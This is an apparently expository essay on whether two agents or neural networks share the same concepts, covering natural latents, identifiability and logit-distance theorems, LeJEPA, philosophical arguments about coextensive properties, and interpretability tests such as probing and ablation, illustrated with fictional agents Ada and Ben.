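Suppose that each box now holds two cards cut to the same shape, and that a separate coin toss decides whether each card is red or blue. X₁ is the shape and colour of the first card, and X₂ is the shape and colour of the second. Ada's hidden variable A takes the value K7 for triangles, K1 for squares and so on. It meets two conditions:

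- **Mediation.** Once we know A, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A). Given K7, learning that the first card is red doesn't help us predict the second.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out A from either part alone, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either card shows the shape.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. They prove that if A is a natural latent and Ben's hidden variable B satisfies mediation, then A is a function of B. For example, Ben might store the shape together with the first card's colour, as "M2-red" or "M2-blue". We can translate both into K7 by dropping the colour, but we can't get the colour back from K7. If Ben's variable is also a natural latent, the labels match one-to-one, so translation works in both directions.

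### The proof

Let b be any value of Ben's variable, and let p be the probability, given b, that f₁(X₁) is K7. Ben makes the same predictions as Ada, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree in his model too. Given b, the probability that f₂(X₂) is K7 is therefore also p, and so is the probability that both are K7. By mediation, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given b, so the probability that both are K7 is also p². Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1, and b determines whether Ada's label is K7.

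*stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a proof based on shared information. Once we know B, the two parts of the data share no information. Any quantity we can compute from each part alone must therefore be fixed once we know B, because otherwise the parts would still share information about it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Ada can't get this guarantee any other way. Ben is free to use X₁ as his hidden variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. So if A has to be a function of whatever Ben uses, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

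This part of the proof also shows that the guarantee can be weak. If Ben's hidden variable is a complete picture of the first card, the theorem ensures only that someone could compute K7 from the picture, and Ben may have no label for triangles.

### Equal predictions without a translation

Suppose instead that two cheap sensors look at one card and each reports "triangle" or "square". Each report is equally common, and the sensors agree 90% of the time. Ada thinks that the first sensor is always right, Ben thinks that the second is, and Carl thinks that both make occasional mistakes:

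| Agent | Errors by sensor 1 | Errors by sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 0% |
| Carl | 5.3% | 5.3% |

All three expect two reports of "triangle" 45% of the time. For Carl, the calculation is ½ × 0.947² + ½ × 0.053² ≈ 0.45. They also agree about the other three combinations, and each agent's hidden variable, the shape of the card, satisfies mediation. Yet when Ben's label is the one for triangles, the probability that Ada's is too is only 90%. No dictionary can turn his labels into hers, and no further reports from these sensors would show which of them is right.

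Redundancy fails here. The first sensor can report "triangle" alongside either of the second sensor's reports, so any variable that we could recover with certainty from each sensor alone would need the same value for both of those reports. The same holds the other way round, so the variable could never change. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that this makes exact natural latents fragile. If two fair bits are always equal, we can recover one bit of shared information from either. If we replace the second with a random bit 1% of the time, the two still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but we can no longer recover any shared information with certainty from each bit alone.

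### Approximate natural latents

Real agents therefore need a version that tolerates errors. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A that remains once we know B, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and each part of the data leaves at most ε_red of uncertainty about A, then

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Ben's variable is the bias, and Ada's records which side came up more often in the first batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Ada's variable.

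We can roughly estimate this number. After 1,000 tosses we know the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority in the other batch is seriously uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of ½. About 6% of the possible biases are that close, and each contributes up to one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, Ben's variable determines Ada's to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines Ada's record, we can count the error only once and lower the bound to 0.058 bits.

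Ada's record isn't a natural latent, however, because "mostly heads" leaves out information that the two batches share. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 as well. The exact bias captures this, but *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that one batch always leaves about half a bit of the exact bias to learn from the other. However long the first batch is, a second of equal length halves the variance of our estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias.

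Rounding a die's bias makes it easier to determine from the rolls, so *approximately deterministic natural latents* treats the bias "to reasonable precision" as approximately determined by either of two batches of 1,000 rolls. But rounding also leaves some of the dependence between the batches unexplained. For two nearly identical measurements with normally distributed noise, even the best compromise between determining the value and explaining the dependence leaves the larger of the two errors at about a fifth of a bit. This error matters less when the measurements share a lot of information. Measurements with a correlation of 0.99 share about 2.8 bits, so agents can still have a useful common concept, though not exactly the same one.

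A hidden variable could also include its own randomness, which makes a clean translation harder to find. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate natural latent has this noise, there is also a noiseless one that is nearly as good. The proof they announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* contained an invalid step. In August 2026, Lorell used AI models to find a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* reports that removing the noise multiplies the errors by at most 1,771, and later work reduced this bound to 96. Errors that total 0.01 bits could still become 0.96 bits, which is too much for a simple label. Based on Lorell's numerical tests, the true factor may be close to 2.

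### Nearly equal predictions

The bound above still assumes that the agents' predictions are exactly equal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that we can't simply relax this assumption. Suppose a machine receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Ada is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Ben is almost certain that the output is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

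About 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, far fewer than the million bits they are predicting. But Ada's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Ben's is empty, since he thinks there is nothing to explain. Both latents satisfy their conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. So two agents can be fairly close by this measure and still have natural latents that differ by a million bits.

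In the comments, one reader objected that the two agents live in very different worlds, and doubted that people and AI systems with similar evidence would differ in this way. That seems reasonable, because Ada and Ben could settle their disagreement by comparing one output with its input. The example is still a serious problem for a general guarantee, since we would have to know in advance that no such disagreement remained. A partial fix is to construct each agent's latent with a standard procedure that resamples each part of the data given the others. This bounds the mismatch, but the bound grows with the number of parts.

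### Interoperable semantics

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) applies natural latents to the meanings of words. It starts from the fact that children often learn a word from only a few examples. If they treated all 2^(2^1,000,000) yes-or-no functions of a million-bit picture as possible meanings, they would need an impossible number of examples to single one out, so they must be choosing from a much smaller set. The essay proposes that words attach to variables that different minds can translate into each other's terms, with natural latents as the first candidates. It calls this project interoperable semantics.

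In a small test in the essay, a program sorted about 150 iris flowers into clusters twice, using four measurements and a different random start each time. The cluster labels had about 1.57 bits of uncertainty. Knowing a flower's label from one run left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other, below the theoretical limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits. The runs therefore found much the same clusters, but this was an easy case because both used the same program and measurements. The limits also ignored the difference between the two runs' predictions, the gap that the million-bit machine exploits.

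The theorem also assumes that both agents divide the data into the same parts. If Ada treats each card as a part and Ben treats all the shapes as one part and all the colours as another, the theorem doesn't apply. The essay suggests that agents will at least agree about which things are near each other in space and time. This is plausible for cards in a box, but it's unclear how to apply it to concepts such as democracy or addition.

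Critics also question whether the wider research programme is getting closer to serious tests. *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* contrasts it with work on the internals of trained networks, which is already producing evidence about whether separate networks learn the same things. Wentworth answers that he has plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the idea, but that the details he hasn't settled make it hard to know what an experiment would measure. That may justify waiting, but until someone finds approximate natural latents in two large networks, we won't know whether the theorem's guarantee applies to them.

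### When equal outputs force equal representations

For neural networks there are guarantees of a more specific kind, called identifiability theorems. They apply to networks, including most language models, whose last step compares a vector f(x) for the input x with a vector g(y) for each possible output y. For any two outputs y and y₀,

log[P(y | x) ÷ P(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that if two such networks give every output the same probability for every input, a linear map converts one network's vectors f(x) into the other's. The main condition, diversity, requires the vectors to vary in every direction of the space.

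For example, suppose Ada's last layer holds two numbers, a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is the log odds of "square" against "triangle" and a₂ is the log odds of "pentagon" against "triangle". In Ben's network, the same two quantities are b₁ + b₂ and 2b₂. If the networks always give the same probabilities, then a₁ = b₁ + b₂ and a₂ = 2b₂. A state (3, 1) in Ben's network then always corresponds to (4, 2) in Ada's, and we can solve the equations to go the other way. Because we didn't use the earlier layers to find this translation, they can have completely different designs, but the theorem also doesn't guarantee a translation between them.

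No two separately trained networks give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers usually measure the difference with the KL divergence, which we used earlier to compare the beliefs that two messages produce. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) showed that the KL divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map makes their representations similar.

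This is because very unlikely outputs add very little to the divergence. If one network gives an output a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, that output adds only about 0.000014. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 13.8, and the vectors inside the networks have to differ enough to produce that gap.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a different measure does give a guarantee. Logits are the scores that a network turns into probabilities, and the logit distance d is the square root of the average squared difference between two networks' scores. If m is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the scores in the direction where they vary least, among the m directions the network uses, then

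similarity ≥ 1 − d² ÷ (mμ),

where a similarity of 1 means that a linear map turns one representation into the other. A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no output's probability is below some minimum τ, but the limit on d² is 4(log τ)² ÷ τ times the KL divergence. With 100,000 possible outputs, τ can be at most 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million.

Nielsen and colleagues tested this by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher". On an artificial task, every student was 99.9% accurate, but those trained to match the teacher's logits had a similarity of 0.999 to it, compared with 0.58 for those trained on KL divergence. On pictures of birds, the teacher's last layer also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Linear probes recovered these from the KL students at barely above the chance rate of 3%, even though these students named the birds more accurately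 than the logit students did. The KL students may have kept some of this information in a form that linear probes miss. Even so, two networks can give much the same answers while a probe that works on one fails on the other.

### Recovering the world's own variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA training recovers the variables behind the observations, and not just another network's version of them. The proof assumes that the world has independent, normally distributed hidden variables z, such as positions and speeds, which an unknown process mixes to produce the network's observations. The network receives these observations in pairs, such as neighbouring video frames, and each variable changes slightly at random between the two. Training pushes the network to represent both observations in a pair similarly while keeping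 its representations normally distributed overall, which prevents it from representing every observation the same way.

Under these conditions, the best possible representation is Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. To see why, let ρ be the correlation between a variable's values in the two frames. A linear function of the variable has the same correlation between frames, while purely quadratic and cubic functions have correlations of only ρ² and ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic, by variance, has a correlation of 0.855. Any nonlinear distortion makes the representations of the two frames less alike, so training that makes them as alike as possible removes it.

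If Ada's and Ben's networks both reach this optimum in the same world, Ada's state is Q_A z and Ben's is Q_B z, so a rotation translates one into the other. *mini-vec2vec* found something close to this between text models. But here we could never identify the correct rotation from relations alone, because a cloud of normally distributed points looks the same from every direction and so has even more symmetries than the colour circle. We would need to show both networks some of the same scenes.

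Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds of this general type, only those with normally distributed variables give the guarantee. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map recovered over 99.9% of the variation in up to 1,024 variables. A card's shape, triangle or square, isn't normally distributed, so the theorem doesn't cover K7.

### Does equal information mean equal content?

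When translation works in both directions, Ada's and Ben's variables carry the same information about the observations, given what both expect to see. Suppose they both expect every triangle to be red and every other card to be blue. If Ada's variable records whether a card is a triangle and Ben's records whether it is red, each is a function of the other on the cards they expect. But a blue triangle is possible, and it would make Ada's thought true and Ben's false. So a perfect translation doesn't even guarantee the same truth conditions. K7 and M2 do have the same truth conditions, but that follows from geometry, not from the translation.

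Someone who thinks that roles in reasoning must match will ask for still more. The dictionary pairs K7 with M2 based only on when each label occurs, so it would pair them even if Ada and Ben drew different conclusions from them, or if Ben stored M2 and never used it again.

A missing translation also doesn't prove that the contents differ. When the two cheap sensors disagree, Ada thinks the card is a triangle and Ben thinks it is a square. Their labels carry different information, since hers follows the first sensor and his follows the second. But we would naturally say that they disagree about the shape of one card, which is possible only if "triangle" means the same for both.

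## Testing two labels that pick out the same property

Ada and Ben are fictional, so we can decide how each works and then deduce what any test would show. Suppose each has a counter and a check. Ada's counter counts sides and Ben's counts corners. A figure passes the check only if it is closed and straight-sided. If a figure passes and the count is three, Ada stores K7 and Ben stores M2.

### Removing the check

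Suppose we first switch off the check in both agents, so that each stores a label based on the count alone. A corner is a point where two sides meet, so an open path always has one fewer corner than sides.

| Figure | Sides | Corners | Ada stores | Ben stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | K7 | M2 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | K1 | M6 |
| Open path of three segments | 3 | 2 | K7 | nothing |
| Open path of four segments | 4 | 3 | K1 | M2 |

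If box 2 holds an open path of three segments, the path has three sides but not three corners, so one label applies to it and the other does not. The altered agents' thoughts about box 2 are therefore true in different situations, and they express different propositions on any view that distinguishes propositions by their truth conditions.

The open paths show that Ada's counter responds to sides and Ben's to corners. They don't show that the original agents' thoughts differ, because we changed the agents to get this result. Similarly, a smoke alarm without its dust filter goes off when there is dust, but it doesn't follow that the complete alarm was signalling "smoke or dust".

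### Restoring the check

With the check back on, no possible figure separates K7 from M2. If you follow the outline of any closed straight-sided figure in one direction, each side leads to one corner and each corner comes at the end of one side, so the figure has as many corners as sides. Showing the agents stranger polygons would therefore not help.

Ada and Ben can still label a partly hidden figure differently. For example, a flap might cover one corner of a triangle so that only Ada stores her label. Ben has then missed a triangle, which doesn't give M2 different truth conditions. His mistake is some evidence of how he works, but we have to examine his internal processing to learn more.

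Suppose each agent also has the other's kind of counter, which it uses for some unrelated job. K7 still depends on the side count and M2 on the corner count. We show both agents a triangle and change one count at a time:

| Change inside both agents | Ada stores | Ben stores |
|---|---|---|
| None | K7 | M2 |
| Turn off the side counter | nothing | M2 |
| Turn off the corner counter | K7 | nothing |
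| Set the side count to four | K1 | M2 |
| Set the corner count to four | K7 | M6 |

K7 disappears when we turn off Ada's side counter. That alone would prove little, since we might have damaged her network generally, but K7 remains when we turn off her corner counter, so the damage is specific. The last two changes are even more informative because they put the agents in a state that corresponds to a closed figure with different numbers of sides and corners. Although no such figure can exist, the agents can be in that state, so we can vary their internal counts of sides and corners separately.

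We can also test what each agent concludes from its label. We close box 2, so that the agents have only their labels to go on, and ask how many edging strips and how many corner caps the figure needs. If neither agent knows that closed figures have as many sides as corners, Ada can answer only the question about strips, and Ben only the one about caps. Once we teach them this rule, both answer "three" to both questions, though Ada needs an extra step to work out the number of caps, and Ben needs one to work out the number of strips.

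### Sober's detectors

Ben's check and counter are arranged like the two detectors in Sober's argument. The second detector, like Ben's counter, is sensitive to angles. As Marshall explains, it would pass an open figure with four sides, or three loose pieces of wire, each bent once, which have six straight segments in total. If Sober is right, having three angles and having three sides are different properties even for closed figures, so M2 could represent one and K7 the other.

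Sober could answer Marshall's reply that only the angles matter once the wire is inside the second detector. When the wire enters the machine, being closed and having three angles both matter, and together they cause it to come out. To reach Sober's conclusion, we have to merge these two causes into one, the wire's being a closed figure with three angles. But anyone who thinks necessarily coextensive properties are identical will say this cause is also the wire's being a closed figure with three sides. We can't reject that answer without assuming there are two properties, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

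Marshall also considers machines that detect circles. All the points on a circle are equally far from its centre, and its curvature is the same everywhere. Suppose a machine fixes one end of a rod inside a wire loop and tries to turn the rod all the way round with the other end touching the wire. The machine seems to measure distance, but the rod would also fail to go round if the curvature varied. With only one detector, we have no reason to prefer either description. With several detectors that measure different things, we again face the problem of merging their separate effects into one cause.

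A trained network may be more like the machine with the rod. It may not have a counter and a check that we can switch off separately, especially if it was trained only on closed figures. We might find one mechanism that responds to triangles and have no good reason to say that it counts sides rather than corners.

The natural reply to Sober is that the two detectors detect the same property in different ways. A mercury thermometer relies on a liquid expanding and an infrared one on radiation, but both measure temperature. Likewise, K7 and M2 could stand for one property that Ada detects from a figure's sides and Ben from its corners. This explains all our test results, but it doesn't prove that there is only one property.

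Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, describes the dispute as a stalemate. Frank Jackson and Bart Streumer find it intuitive that there is only one property, and worry that there would otherwise be absurdly many, since we can describe the same things in endlessly many ways. Their opponents reply that only some of these descriptions pick out different properties. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, argues against treating all necessarily coextensive properties as identical. On the other side, *The identity of the categorical and the dispositional* asks for an explanation of how, in a particular case, two properties could each guarantee the other without being the same. Following the outline of a figure explains why the counts agree, but someone who believes in one property can say that this only shows we have described one shape twice.

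Suikkanen proposes using Leibniz's law, on which things are identical if and only if they have all the same properties. Properties can themselves have properties, such as the power to set off a detector. But how the law applies depends on what a property is. If a property is just a rule that assigns to each possible situation the things that have it, then "three-sided closed figure" and "three-cornered closed figure" give the same rule and so name the same property. If properties exist in their own right, the two labels might name properties with different powers. We can't find out which account is correct by experimenting on Ada and Ben.

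### What the four views say about the results

The four views can accept all the results and still disagree about whether K7 and M2 have the same content:

| Result | Same truth conditions | Same role in reasoning | Same position | Relative to a scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check, an open path of three segments gets K7 but not M2 | Different | Different | Different, if we compare responses to open figures | Different, unless only closed figures matter |
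| With the check, every figure in full view gets both labels or neither | Same | Not enough to decide | Same, if the other labels also match | Same, for sorting and fetching |
| Losing the side counter stops only K7, and losing the corner counter stops only M2 | Same, by different routes | Different, if these causes count | Same, unless the counts belong to the structure | Different, for predicting faults |
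| Before learning the rule, only Ada can infer that the figure needs three strips | Same | Different, if this inference counts | Same, unless it affects the distances | Different, for predicting their conclusions |
| After learning the rule, both can infer the strips and the caps | Same | Same, if only conclusions count | Same | Same, for predicting answers but not speed |

The first row applies only to the agents without the check. In the other rows, the labels always have the same truth conditions, so someone who thinks that is enough for them to express the same proposition can treat everything we found inside as a fact about how the agents work. That option isn't open to someone who thinks roles must match, who also has to say which causes and inferences count. By Frege's test, an agent that had both labels and didn't know the rule would have two different thoughts. The table doesn't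 settle the harder question of whether two agents with one label each also have different thoughts.

### Unit tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) was an early attempt to turn a philosophical theory of concepts into a set of tests. In programming, a unit test is a small check that one part of a program does what it should. Lovering and Pavlick based their tests on conditions that Fodor set out in 1998, including that concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes.

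They drew simple images with three layouts, three shapes, and either clean or fuzzy edges. This made 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, which had invented names such as "dax" and "blick". A dax, for example, combined ovals, a horizontal layout and clean edges. They used five image networks, three of them already trained on other pictures, and ran four tests:

- To see whether the labels depended on the right features, they changed one feature of an image and kept the rest as similar as possible. The networks chose the right name about 98% of the time. When 99% of the training images in each class had the same colour, the three pretrained networks still scored about 75% on images that broke this pattern, compared with 5.6% for guessing.
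- To see whether a concept was the same in different combinations, they trained a probe to recognise, say, a vertical layout in some classes and tested it on others. It was right about 75% of the time after seeing the layout in only one class, and did better after seeing it in many.
- To see whether they could separate the concepts, they removed information about one feature from the activity. Probes could then mostly no longer detect that feature, but could still detect the others.
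- To see whether the concepts affected the networks' answers, they removed a feature in the same way and asked for the name. Without layout, a network should have confused classes that differed only in layout. All five networks kept telling them apart far more often than chance, so all five failed.

The last result could mean that the networks named the images without using the concepts the probes had found, or that the removal didn't work properly. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each feature, and removing more directions damaged all the concepts. They point out that their tests apply to a network together with the tools for examining it, so a failure doesn't show which one caused it.

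Ada could produce the same result if she stores the side count in two places, our probe reads only one of them, and K7 depends on the other. If we erase the copy the probe reads, we can no longer detect the side count, but K7 still appears. We might then wrongly conclude that K7 doesn't depend on counting sides. I would therefore give much more weight to a specific disruption, such as Ada losing K7 but keeping her other abilities, than to seeing no disruption at all.

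K7 and M2 would both pass the first test if we used only closed figures. The tests also compare each network with the correct names, not with another network's internal states. So passing them is evidence that an agent has a concept, but it doesn't show that two agents that pass have the same one.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Lovering and Pavlick called their removal operation "ablate". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adopted the name and defined the operation more strictly, as part of a method for testing the three criteria for representation that Geiger and colleagues also use.

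The pattern must first carry information about the property. We can show this by training a probe that does well on new inputs. If Z is the property and h the activity, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activity. A probe's average error, measured in bits, is at least H(Z | h). If box 2 is equally likely to hold any of four shapes, H(Z) is 2 bits. A probe with an average error of 0.3 bits then shows that Ada's activity carries at least 1.7 bits about the shape.

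The system must also use this information. To test this, we reduce the information about the property, leave information about other properties nearly unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" a probability of 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, its answer may be worse, but we have probably disturbed information about tense.

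Finally, the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" to be a verb. If we change the activity so that it represents a noun, and the model then accepts the sentence, this supports the explanation that it had taken "waltzes" to be a verb. We could run the same test when Ada stores K7 for a badly lit square. If we correct her state and she orders four strips of edging instead of three, the earlier state misrepresented the figure.

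K7 and M2 can both meet these criteria for the property of being a triangle, but the criteria don't settle whether K7 represents three-sided closed figures or three-cornered ones. Probes for the two would be trained on the same examples with the same answers, so they would be the same probe, and we couldn't remove one kind of information and leave the other. Harding accepts that when we can't separate two properties in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents. We can separate the counters, because an open path of three segments has different numbers of sides and corners. We can train one probe for sides and another for corners on such paths, and use interventions to test which count the agent uses.

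*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task. K7 might then represent triangles when Ada is fetching cards but not when she is ordering edging, which makes it harder to explain both activities with one representation. The paper also argues that the possibility of error needn't be a separate criterion. The use criterion has more support. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system, and that a system can carry a lot of information about something without representing it. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that information we can decode from one part of a system may not count as a representation if it never reaches any other part. So if Ben stored M2 and never used it again, a perfect match with K7 would not be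 enough to show that he represented triangles.

### Controls

A convincing comparison of two real networks would have to rule out several ways of getting a good score by accident. For Ada and Ben, I would want at least these controls:

- We should fit the translation on some figures and test it on others that differ in more than small details. If every triangle used for fitting was red, the test should include blue ones. Lovering and Pavlick's probes show why this matters, since they did worse on new combinations after seeing a feature in only one class.
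- We should repeat the fitting with shuffled labels. Harding describes a version in which each type of input gets a random label, so that only memorisation can succeed. If our method can learn that all large red triangles are "squares" and all small red ones "octagons", its success with the real labels means little. Shuffling can also show what score to expect by chance, as in the corrected comparisons of vision and language models.
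- We should include a near miss, a concept that is almost but not quite the same. Suppose Carl stores R5 only for triangles with equal sides. If 40 of 100 cards are triangles and 38 of those have equal sides, R5 agrees with K7 on 98 cards. With 20 more triangles that have unequal sides, agreement falls to 98 out of 120, or about 82%, while M2 still agrees with K7 every time. A test that accepts both R5 and M2 is too lenient.
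- We should limit the complexity of the translation before looking at the results, because a map of unlimited complexity can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Harding suggests preferring the smallest probe that does equally well, and often a linear one. A linear limit can miss information that a network stores in another form, so it would help to report how the score changes as we relax the limit.

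If we change Ada's activity to remove the side count, we should also make random changes of the same size for comparison. Unless K7 survives most of the random changes, its disappearance when we remove the side count is weak evidence about side counting.

Interchange interventions, which copy a state from one input to another, also depend on the agent having represented the original input correctly. Suppose we want to give Ada the state she has for squares, but we take it from an occasion when she mistook a square for a triangle. She will then store K7, and we might conclude that the copied state has no effect on her label, even though it had the effect it should. Harding points out that the inputs themselves don't rule out such a mistake, so we need to check how the agent represented the original figure before copying the state.
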